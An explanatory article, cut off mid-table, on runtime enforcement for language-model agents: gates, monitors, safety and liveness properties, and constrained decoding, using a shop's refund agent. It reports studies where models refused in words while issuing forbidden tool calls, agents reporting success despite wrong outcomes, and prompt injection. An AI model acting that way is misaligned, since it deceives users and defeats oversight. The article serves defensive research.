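# Runtime enforcement for language models beyond output filtering: where checks can be placed, what they can check, and where they fail

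## What runtime enforcement is and how it differs from output filtering

Runtime enforcement keeps a computer system within a set of rules while it runs. A separate component checks each action the system is about to take and stops or changes any that would break a rule. The idea comes from software verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking whether programs behave as specified. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes this component as a proxy between a system and its surroundings that turns incorrect runs into correct ones by suppressing, inserting or replacing events.

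Runtime enforcement matters for language models mostly because of agents, which are language models that pursue a task in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, an agent that can send email or move money can do harm through its actions as well as through what people read. A check on its text may miss those actions entirely.

Consider a customer-service agent for an online shop. It reads customer accounts, sends email and pays refunds, and the shop wants it to keep a policy (a set of written rules) with five entries:

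- R1: verify the customer's identity before opening an account.
- R2: refund at most $200 per customer per day.
- R3: send no confidential data to outside addresses.
- R4: follow every refund with a confirmation.
- R5: write every tool call in valid format.

### The agent loop

Agents work in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent handling a refund request would go through the same steps.

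1. Input. A customer writes that a $120 kettle arrived broken. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's message.
2. Model call. The model reads the prompt and writes its response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many models write out some reasoning first.
3. Proposed tool call. The response contains either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "pay_refund, customer 4417, amount 120". No money has moved yet.
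4. Execution and result. The harness runs the request against the payment system and appends the result to the prompt.
5. Next model call. The model reads the longer prompt and may ask for another tool, for instance to send an email. An agent can go round this part of the loop hundreds of times.
6. Answer. Once the model stops requesting tools, it writes a message to the customer and the turn ends.

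The ordered record of all this, with inputs and results, is the trace.

Enforcement is practical because a developer can put a check between steps 3 and 4. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own; it emits a structured request, and other code carries out the operation. Developers can also put checks in other places, and each placement lets the check inspect different information.

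| Place of the check | What the check reads | What it could do for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The unfinished text, as the model writes it | Exclude any token that would make a refund request malformed (R5) |
| Reasoning | The model's written reasoning or plan | Flag a plan that skips the identity check (R1) |
| Tool call | The name and arguments of the request, along with the trace and the shop's records | Reject a refund that would take the day's total past $200 (R2) |
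| Data flow | Where each piece of data came from and where it is going | Stop account data on its way to a stranger's inbox (R3) |
| Environment | What reaches the operating system, the network or the payment service | Refuse a payment whichever program asked for it |
| Final output | The message to the customer | Withhold a reply that contains another customer's address |

Developers cannot always use this gap. Some of Anthropic's tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished by the time the application receives the response, so a check at step 3 comes too late to stop them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) makes the general point that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. A checkpoint in front of the tools, for example, cannot evaluate a network connection that the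 agent's code opens directly.

### Filters, monitors and gates

An output filter receives only the text a model has produced, and passes, edits or withholds it. A monitor observes a run and detects violations, whether or not it can stop them. Before an action takes effect, a gate must allow it, block it, change it or refer it to a person.

The older literature separates detecting violations from preventing them in much the same way. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), runtime verification flags a violation, runtime adaptation may let it happen and then limits the damage, and enforcement changes the run itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record and check what agents do, also sorts checks by when they happen, and assigns those after execution to debugging, audit and recovery.

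Now suppose the agent pays the customer $350 at step 4, which breaks R2. A filter on the final answer at step 6 can at most withhold that answer, and by then the customer has the money. If the answer was also meant to serve as the confirmation, withholding it makes the shop break R4 as well.

Often an output filter would have nothing to flag. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures of a small model, gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. In such cases the agent can confidently report success. The paper's remedy was a gate in the strict sense, a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or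 "reject" without calling another model. The 78% comes from one benchmark of 50 tasks, with tools that enforce very little. If a tool checks its own preconditions, the same mistake produces a visible error.

A model can refuse a request in its final message while making tool calls to carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models for this by giving them mock tools and requests they ought to refuse. In one run, the model replied that it must follow data protection protocols, but it also used forbidden parameters in calls to the tools for querying clinical data and exporting documents. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A filter that checked only the final messages would have let these through because they were refusals.

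Some of these models may have looked first and declined afterwards, but the order of events does not always show which ones did. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports this sequence in open-weight models, which issue the retrieval call and then decline in words. Declining at that point makes no difference under R1, which forbids opening the account, because the model has already opened it.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs of five open models with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. The requests in the runs with tools also named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

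A streaming filter falls on the boundary between output filtering and runtime enforcement because it reads the response as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that scores the text at every token and halts generation once the score passes a threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes one that stops generation if the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.975 at any token or stays at 0.70 or above for two tokens in a row.

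A filter that reads text as it is generated can make two errors that a filter on finished text cannot. It may flag the beginning of a response that would have turned out harmless. For example, a sentence that opens with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may continue as a refusal. It may also flag harmful text only after the reader has seen it. Preventing this second error depends as much on the code that stops the output as on the classifier. When Sharma and colleagues had outsiders try to break their system, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful content.

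When the harm is in the text itself, then, a streaming filter acts as a gate for all the words still to come. It could interrupt the shop's agent as it starts to read out another customer's address. It would not stop the agent from issuing a refund, because Lenin and colleagues put tool calls out of scope except as text that appears in the response.

### System prompts and access control

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. This helps, but models still attempt forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira added a paragraph that told the models to verify authorisation before any tool call, and the share of runs with a forbidden attempt fell from 69% to 27% for GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was the most careful of the three prompts they tried, and the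 share varied across the three by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues also found that the benefit varied by model. Safety wording cut the gap between refusing and acting from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

A prompt changes what the model is likely to request, but it can't stop a request the model has already made. Even its influence on requests is unreliable because, as Microsoft explained when announcing a specification with eight interception points for agents in June 2026, the prompt's instructions travel in the same stream of text as user input, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a support ticket, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

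By contrast, when Cartagena and Teixeira switched on blocking, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but less personal data ended up in their replies. The experiment could have missed a change in attempts smaller than 10 to 13 points. These results seem to support using blocking alongside the prompt, but they don't justify counting the prompt as enforcement.

Access control is enforcement. An agent without permission to send email cannot send it, whatever its prompt contains and even if someone has tampered with the prompt. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) expresses the usual form of access control as a function that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of allowed actions, and 1, meaning a violation, if it is not. The result does not depend on the agent's earlier steps or the details of the request.

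The shop's agent needs all three of its permissions to do its job, so a list of allowed actions does little to constrain it. The list can keep the agent from deleting accounts, but it cannot express R1, which depends on the order of two permitted actions. A cap of $200 on each payment would do more, but it would still allow four refunds of $60 on the same day, a total of $240. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for Slack, the workplace chat service, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The boundary between access control and runtime enforcement is not sharp, since Toyoda and colleagues list access-control systems that also test the arguments of a call and some that track the flow of information.

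### Harmless steps, harmful sequences

Kaptein and colleagues base their argument on a short example. An agent reads a database, which is harmless, and sends an email to someone outside the company, which may be harmless too. But if the read comes before the email, the two steps together may be a leak, and they write that "No inspection of either step alone reveals the violation."

That claim is slightly too strong, because a content filter can catch a social security number in an email, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. The argument holds when nothing in the data shows where it came from, as with an account balance or a paraphrased complaint. In those cases, the question can't be answered from the email alone.

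They make the history an input to the check. A policy becomes a function π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ), where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the steps so far, *s\** the proposed next action, and Σ a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. It returns the probability that the action would violate the rule. Identical inputs must give the same probability, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. Access control is the special case that uses only *A* and the type of *s\**. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it does not evaluate actions.

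One of their sample policies targets leaks. Every data source carries a sensitivity label. If the proposed action sends data outside, its score is the highest label among the sources the agent has accessed so far, divided by the maximum of the scale. Otherwise, the score is 0. For example, if the shop labels its accounts 3 on a scale that ends at 4, an external email scores 0 before the agent has opened an account and 0.75 afterwards.

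But the refund confirmation that R4 requires also goes to an outside address after the agent has opened the account, and it scores 0.75 too. The policy tracks whether the agent has accessed confidential data, not whether the email contains any. It will therefore either block legitimate confirmations or need a more detailed record of where the data went.

Scores from several policies combine as *v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>), which Kaptein and colleagues interpret as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. This interpretation is correct only if violations of the different rules are independent, which they seldom will be when the rules concern the same email. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so several low scores can block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The paper lists this among its open problems.

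The paper reports no experiments and presents its contribution as conceptual. Kyvvu, the company behind its reference implementation, is among the authors' affiliations. Kyvvu's product treats the scores as grades of severity because the operational data needed to calibrate them does not yet exist at scale. The main argument is logical and doesn't depend on experiments. A check that receives only the current step returns the same verdict whatever came before, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. Data would be needed to show how often agents leak in this way. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Li and colleagues in which individually benign tool calls combined into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%, but those were deliberate attacks, so the figure is little evidence of how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

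The five rules need different amounts of history. R5 needs none, because its check only looks at whether the request is well formed. R1's check has to find an identity check earlier in the trace, and R3's has to establish what the agent has read. R2's needs records from outside the run, of refunds that other runs paid to the same customer that day. R4 depends on what happens after the refund. A confirmation that is missing when the refund goes through may still arrive a minute later, so its absence doesn't prove a violation. A gate works well for what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows at some definite point in the trace, but R4 as the shop has written it is not one of them.

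## Deciding which rules can be checked while the system runs

Anyone writing a policy for an agent has to work out which of its rules a check could decide. Most of the rules people want are what engineers call invariants, conditions that must hold at every step of a run. They differ mainly in the information a check needs to decide them. The table lists the kinds from easiest to hardest to check. The last row is a rule the shop hasn't written down but would presumably want.

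| Kind of rule | Example at the shop | What the check has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A refund request names a customer and an amount (R5) | The request |
| Parameter bounds | No single refund exceeds $200 | The request and a fixed number |
| Order of actions | An identity check comes before opening an account (R1) | Whom the agent has verified so far |
| Running totals | A customer gets at most $200 in refunds per day (R2) | A sum for each customer and day, across all runs |
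| Data provenance | Nothing from an account record goes to an outside address (one reading of R3) | Where each piece of data came from |
| Meaning | No confidential data goes to an outside address (R3 as written) | Whether a given text counts as confidential |
| Many runs together | Customers with similar complaints get similar refunds | How other runs went, or would have gone |

R4 is missing from the table because it depends on what happens after the refund.

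Ordinary code can check format, bounds, order and totals exactly if it gets the right inputs. Kaptein and colleagues expect most of an organisation's rules to be roughly this simple, such as checking whether a certain kind of step has occurred or whether the run has passed a maximum length. They give no count to support this, but it seems plausible. Such rules take little computation to enforce, because the check can update a few values after each step instead of rereading the trace.

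Three of the paper's eight sample policies use only the agent's registration record, so the shop could check them before a task starts. They require that the agent's definition still match the one on file, that its documentation be complete, and that it run only within its permitted hours. The rule about hours doesn't seem to belong in this group, since an agent whose hours end at 17:00 could start a task at 16:55 and still be running at 17:05.

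Ordering rules are easy to write too loosely. Another of the sample policies blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears somewhere earlier in the run. As written, one approval at step 3 permits every external action after it. R1 has the same problem if it accepts any earlier identity check, because the agent can then verify customer 4417 and open the account of customer 4418.

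R3 is harder to check, and how much harder depends on what "confidential" means. If it means "came out of an account record", software can check the rule by tracking labels on the data. If it means whatever a sensible employee would keep private, a person or a model has to judge the text, and a model will sometimes judge wrongly.

### Safety and liveness

The theory of what a monitor can enforce rests on a distinction between rules that forbid something bad and rules that demand something good, which Alpern and Schneider made precise in the 1980s. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) states this distinction for sequences of actions, called traces. Let *P* be a rule, σ and τ be traces, and σ′ ≤ σ mean that σ′ is a beginning of σ.

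- *P* is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For every σ that breaks *P*, there is a finite σ′ ≤ σ such that every τ with σ′ ≤ τ also breaks *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace can still turn out well. For every finite σ, there is a τ with σ ≤ τ that satisfies *P*.

R2 is a safety property because once the agent has refunded a customer $240 in one day, no later action can make that day compliant. R4 is a liveness property because the agent could still later confirm every refund, however many unconfirmed refunds a trace contains.

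Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. A system can break the rule "Verify identity before opening an account, and confirm every refund" by opening an account without verifying identity or by never confirming a refund. Alpern and Schneider showed that any rule about single traces combines one safety property and one liveness property. In principle, a policy author can always separate the part that a gate might handle and look for another way to enforce the rest.

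### Monitors that can only stop a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a bad one.

A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. First, each run must keep or break the rule on its own, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, a run must count as breaking the rule as soon as its steps so far are unacceptable, even if a later step might have corrected the problem, because the monitor can't observe later steps before deciding whether to stop the program. Third, any run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject it at some point during the run.

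Schneider describes the monitors as automata, simple machines that move between states as they read a program's actions. One of them enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. It has two states and starts in "no file read", which permits every action. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read", which has no transition for sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton can't make a transition, so the monitor terminates the program.

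In another of Schneider's examples, which is close to R4, once a customer has paid, the seller may take no action except to deliver the service. An automaton can enforce this rule, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. The customer would want payment to guarantee service, but that is not a safety property.

The monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. Suppose the shop changes R4 to require a confirmation within ten minutes of each refund. This version is a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be repaired later. But the monitor prevents violations by stopping the program, and it can't stop the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. If the limit counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also halts the count. For the shop, an alarm at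 ten minutes may be enough, because an employee can then send the confirmation by hand.

The result means that monitors for different rules can run side by side and together enforce all of them, so the shop can keep one small check per rule. It also means that a monitor for a strict rule enforces every looser rule that the strict one implies, though it stops some runs that the looser rule permits. The leak policy from Kaptein and colleagues gives every external email a high score after the agent has opened an account. It can serve as such a strict rule once the shop sets a blocking threshold.

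### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues argue that some monitors can enforce more than safety properties, contrary to a common belief. They studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can withhold an action, let the program continue as if it had happened, and release it later once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases use the same idea for transactions, whose changes take effect together or not at all.

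An edit automaton could enforce R4 by holding each refund until the agent proposes the matching confirmation and then releasing both. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the customer gets no money, and R4 still holds because no refund took place.

A rule is a renewal property if an endless trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the trace's finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually run an audit", and some rules that are neither. An edit automaton can enforce a renewal property if a program that does nothing satisfies it and software can test whether any given finite trace does.

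R4 qualifies if the agent deals with one customer at a time, but not if it serves many at once in a single endless trace. For example, it might refund Ann, refund Ben, confirm Ann, refund Cal, confirm Ben, refund Dee, and so on. The trace complies because every refund is eventually confirmed. But after the first refund, at least one confirmation is always outstanding, so a monitor that waits until none are outstanding will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about programs that open and close resources, where two resources are enough to cause the problem.

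The shop could avoid this problem by keeping a separate queue for each customer. That would change the order in which actions reach the outside world, which the paper's main theorem doesn't allow, but the paper also gives a looser definition of enforcement under which a harmless reordering would count as the same run. If every run eventually ends, the problem disappears from the theory because every rule is then a renewal property, although a queue could still hold Ann's money for a long time.

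The more serious limitation is that the monitor has to be able to simulate an action's result while holding the action back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email to which the program expects a reply. The monitor can't simulate sending it, because nobody will reply to an email they never received. Refunds may have the same problem. If the confirmation has to quote a reference number that only the payment service can issue, the agent can't write the confirmation until the money has moved.

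### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Researchers judge an enforcement mechanism by whether it is sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. Neither property is enough alone, because a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything. A sound gate has a miss rate of zero, and a transparent gate has a false-block rate of zero.

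In the July preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies both requirements to agents whose actions can't be undone. The gate receives the actions that have taken effect and the one the agent proposes, and must decide before the proposed action happens. Ray defines transparency strictly. At every step of a compliant run, the actions that have taken effect must match those the agent proposed, so the gate can't even delay an action.

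Ray calls the gate's memory a keyed-counter register automaton. It has a fixed set of states, a fixed number of registers that each hold a value, such as a customer number, and counters, which can be separate for each customer.

- For R1, the gate needs a flag and one register. When the agent verifies a customer, the gate sets the flag and stores the customer's number. It then lets the agent open an account only if the numbers match. With a single register, verifying a second customer overwrites the first.
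- For R2, the gate keeps a counter for each customer and day, and allows a refund of *v* dollars only if the counter plus *v* is at most 200. After a $120 refund for a kettle, it would allow another $80 that day but not $90.

By Ray's first theorem, such a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish finite traces that have broken the rule from those that haven't. The theorem excludes rules that no trace could satisfy. Ray acknowledges that most of the ingredients are classical.

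One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The automaton follows the trace, and the gate refuses exactly those actions that would make the automaton reject. The other direction shows why the rule must be a safety property. If it is not, there is a forbidden trace whose every finite beginning can be extended to a compliant trace. A transparent gate must then allow each action in the forbidden trace, so it allows the whole trace.

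The theorem assumes that the gate receives a correct answer to every yes-or-no question about meaning. Ray gives an example of a rule for which this is hard to guarantee: a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, since only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal data. The assumption is easier to meet for R1 and R2, because the gate needs only accurate records and a clock that the model can't influence.

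### Why R4 fails

Ray uses the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" to show that a gate can do less than an edit automaton.

1. The agent proposes a $120 refund. The gate has to allow or block it now.
2. The agent may be about to send the confirmation, in which case the run complies with R4. The gate can't rule this out, so transparency requires it to allow the refund.
3. The money leaves, and the gate can't call it back.
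4. The agent never sends the confirmation. R4 is broken, but there was no bad action to block, because the violation consists of something the agent failed to do.

If the gate blocks the refund at step 2 instead, R4 holds, but the gate also stops runs in which the agent would have sent the confirmation. Replacing the refund with a different action alters those runs too, and replacing it with an equivalent refund leaves the same problem at step 3. Ray shows that a gate that decides partly at random does no better. Asking a person doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable rules either, at least if the person always picks a safe action. Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes.

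The argument depends on irreversibility and on a strict definition of transparency, and a shop may be able to relax one of them. If its payment provider can hold a refund for an hour, the shop can release the money once the confirmation is ready. This delay violates transparency by Ray's definition, but few customers would mind it.

The shop could also rewrite the rule. As in Schneider's seller example, the rule could require the agent to send the matching confirmation after a refund before doing anything else. This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but it doesn't help if the run crashes just after the refund. Alternatively, the shop could give the agent a single tool that pays the refund and then sends the confirmation. Ordinary code would then handle the confirmation and could retry until the email goes out. I would not call either of these R4, but together with an alarm for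 missing confirmations, they cover most of what the shop wanted from R4.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

A mistake in a policy can produce a rule that never blocks anything. If someone types the wrong field name into R2, the counter may stay at zero forever, and the shop will see no violations and assume that nothing is wrong. A tool that checks whether any sequence of actions could trigger a rule would help catch such mistakes.

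Ray proves that no such tool can work for every rule if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray's proof turns a program into a rule that fires exactly when the program halts, so a tool that could always tell from a rule's text whether it will ever fire could also tell whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. Enforcing such a rule is still easy, since the gate only has to update two numbers at each step.

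A policy with a store-credit balance and a loyalty-points balance, both of which rise and fall, has counters of this sort. Some rules about them can still be analysed, either because the rule is simple or because the shop caps both balances, which in principle lets a tool search all the combinations.

Ray shows that a tool can always find the answer for a more limited class of rules, in which counters only go up, the rule compares each counter with fixed numbers, and each customer's counters stay separate from everyone else's.

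- Totals above the cap are all alike. If R2 counts in whole dollars, the tool needs to consider only the totals from 0 to 200 and "more than 200", which makes 202 cases.
- One customer is enough. Since no customer's total affects another's, R2 can fire for somebody exactly when it can fire for a single customer considered alone.

The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory the tool needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule, although the search may still take very long. Ray also wrote a script that compares the simplified and full versions for caps up to three and traces up to five actions, and describes it as a regression check rather than a mechanised proof.

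This class covers per-customer caps, R1, and revocation rules such as "send nothing more after the customer withdraws consent". It also covers R2's daily limit, because the gate can start a new counter for each customer each day instead of resetting an old one. It does not cover "never refund a customer more than they have paid", because that rule compares two totals. The shop can still enforce that rule, but Ray's guarantee that a tool can analyse it does not apply.

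### Rules that no single run can break

Suppose two customers report the same fault in the same model of kettle, and one gets a $120 refund while the other gets a $20 voucher. Both runs satisfy R1 to R5, and neither trace looks wrong, so the unequal treatment is visible only when someone compares the two.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for rules of this kind. An ordinary rule about traces amounts to the set of traces that satisfy it. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system satisfies it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of them. Their examples include secure information flow and service-level agreements, which may promise a certain average response time.

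R3 is harder to check than it looks because it involves information flow. Schneider pointed out in 2000 that whether one value reveals another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. For example, the agent might tell a courier "no inspection needed" only when the customer's account shows high spending. The message contains no account data, but a courier who knows this pattern learns something about the account. A monitor that observes only one run can't detect this. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent from sending anything to couriers after it has opened an account.

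R2 also involves several runs, but the shop can treat all its runs as one long trace with a shared ledger. The daily total is then an ordinary safety property of that trace.

This works less well for equal treatment. From the joint trace, the shop could calculate how often two groups of customers get refunds, but a gap after fifty cases may close over the next fifty, so there may be no definite point at which the agent has broken the rule. The shop could set an arbitrary limit, such as a maximum gap of ten percentage points at any time after the first hundred cases. But a gate that enforced this limit would sometimes refuse a customer's refund because of what other customers had received, which would be unfair to that customer. The gate could instead block any decision that differs from an earlier one on an identical claim, but identical claims are rare, and it is hard to decide which differences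 between claims should count.

### Choosing where each rule belongs

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for sorting rules by where an organisation should implement them. The policy author takes an objective from a standard or an internal policy and rewrites it as a tuple with seven entries: who acts, the type of action, the resource or effect at stake, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep, and the person responsible.

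R2 fits easily. The agent (who) pays a refund (action) from the shop's funds (resource). The precondition is that the customer's total for the day stays within $200, and the decision is to allow or block the refund. The evidence is a log entry with the running total, and the head of customer service might be responsible. The rule "Treat customers fairly" doesn't fit because it doesn't give a precondition specific enough to check.

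Six criteria then indicate whether the rule suits a check at runtime:

- **Timing:** the harm has to be prevented before the action, because a later review would come too late.
- **Observability:** software can see the relevant facts before the action.
- **Determinacy:** the policy's author can write the rule crisply.
- **Judgement:** applying it takes little social or ethical judgement.
- **Reversibility:** mistakes are hard to undo.
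- **Evidence:** the organisation can log the outcome and attribute it clearly.

Finally, the rule goes to one or more of four layers. The governance layer holds the intentions, thresholds, exceptions and responsibilities. The design-time layer determines which tools and permissions the agent has. The runtime layer contains gates and other live checks, and the assurance layer contains logs, audits and incident reviews. Ambiguous, high-impact decisions in any layer go to a person by default.

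In an example about a purchasing agent, Koch rates two rules "high" for runtime enforcement: only approved vendors may receive orders, and purchases above €5,000 need human approval. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and contestable gets a "low" rating.

Koch presents the criteria as heuristics and hasn't tested them on deployed agents. They also leave out whether a rule is a safety property, which is the question Schneider and Ray address. R4 does well on four of the six criteria because it is crisp, needs no judgement, concerns events that software can see, and leaves clear evidence, but no gate of Ray's kind can enforce it. It therefore makes sense to check whether a rule is a safety property before scoring it.

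### Human oversight, record-keeping and equal treatment

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, which Kaptein and colleagues describe as systems that make or support consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also let it decide who may buy on credit.

In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". In the European Commission's original proposal, the earlier date was for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and the later one was for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

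Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and intervene when necessary. Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically. Koch designed the criteria with ISO and NIST standards in mind, but they can be applied to concrete versions of these duties and to equal treatment as follows.

| Criterion | A person approves large refunds (Article 14) | The log records every tool call (Article 12) | Similar complaints get similar refunds |
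|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the money leaves | Before the call for the request, afterwards for the result | Mostly afterwards, once a pattern shows |
| Observability | Good | Good | Poor, since it takes other runs and perhaps data the shop doesn't hold |
| Determinacy | High | High, once the shop has chosen the fields | Low |
| Judgement | Little for the gate, much for the reviewer | Little | Much |
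| Reversibility | Hard to undo | Hard, because lost records may be unrecoverable | Often possible, by paying the difference |
| Evidence | Clear | Clear | Ambiguous |

A gate can implement part of Article 14 by holding a large refund until an authorised person approves it, but it can't check whether that person read the case first. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers given too much context and too little time may approve requests without properly considering them, and that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of the article while defeating its purpose. The shop therefore also has to use the other layers to choose a threshold that keeps the number of requests manageable, give staff a way to halt the agent, and check afterwards how long reviewers take and how often they refuse.

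Article 12's logging requirement involves both safety and liveness. "No tool call runs until the log contains the request" is a safety rule about order, like R1, and a gate can enforce it. "The log eventually contains the result of every call" is a liveness rule, like R4. If the system crashes between a payment and its log entry, no gate can supply the missing record, though an auditor can see from the request without a result where to look.

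Kaptein and colleagues would also log the verdict on each action and the version of the policy in force. They note that such a log contains the data it is supposed to protect, and suggest restricting access to the contents of each step more tightly than access to the record of decisions.

Koch's example of the supplier ranking supports handling equal treatment through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions, rather than at the gate. The shop could write a table of standard refunds for common faults, compare outcomes across groups of customers every month, and let customers appeal to a person. A gate could enforce the table with simple parameter bounds, which would have prevented the $20 voucher. But if the table gives less for faults that mostly affect customers in one region, the gate will enforce that difference too.

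## Constraining what the model can write, token by token

R5 requires every tool call to be in valid format, and a developer can enforce it while the model is still writing the call. Constrained decoding does this by ruling out, at each step, the tokens that would make the text invalid. It acts only on the model's output probabilities, unlike methods that alter the model's internal activations.

### How masking works

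Suppose the shop accepts refund requests of the form `{"tool": "pay_refund", "customer": 4417, "amount": 120}`, and the model has written everything up to the amount.

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Say it gives 0.5 to `120`, 0.2 to `100` and 0.3 to `"about`.
2. A parser, a program that compares the text so far with a grammar, works out which tokens can still lead to a valid request. The grammar requires a number here, which rules out `"about`.
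3. The decoder sets the probability of every excluded token to zero. Engineers call this masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, so that `120` now has 0.71 and `100` has 0.29.
5. It draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and returns to step 1, until the request is complete.

Let *p* be the model's distribution over the next token and *V* the set of tokens the grammar permits after the text so far. With masking, the probability of drawing token *x* is *p*(*x*)/*Z* if *x* is in *V* and 0 otherwise, where *Z* is the sum of *p* over *V*.

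A finite automaton like Schneider's can serve as the parser for flat formats. JSON allows objects inside objects to any depth, so its parser also needs a stack to track open brackets. Most systems therefore describe the format with a context-free grammar.

The guarantee for R5 follows from step 2. Because the decoder only adds tokens that leave a valid ending within reach, any request it finishes is valid. But a model filling in a text field can keep writing until it reaches its token limit, which leaves the brackets open. Finishing also requires at least one permitted token at every step, an assumption that *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) makes explicit. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Responses that ran out of tokens may explain some of the remaining invalid outputs. The shop's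 harness should therefore still parse every request and refuse to run an incomplete one.

Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that OpenAI's service did not provide them, so outsiders could not use masking there. Providers now do the masking themselves, although among the models Lee and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's offered it for formats other than JSON.

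A grammar can limit parameter values as well as format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) restricted answers to competition problems to whole numbers from 0 to 999. The shop could enforce R2 by building a new grammar for each request that permits only amounts within what is left of the customer's $200.

Constrained decoding could turn a forbidden refund into one that is permitted but wrong. Suppose the customer has $80 left, the model is about to refund $90, and it writes numbers digit by digit. It writes 9, which the grammar permits because $9 is within the limit. Any second digit would bring the amount to at least $90, so the decoder closes the request at $9, which complies with R2 but is the wrong amount. A gate would have blocked the $90 refund and could have told the agent why.

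### How masking distorts the model's choices

The $9 refund is an example of a general problem. The mask allows a token if any valid ending can still follow it, even if the model is very unlikely to write that ending.

Suppose a model starts its output with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1). It then reaches a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Start | Probability of start | Probability of a valid ending | Probability of both | Share among valid outputs | Share under masking |
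|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

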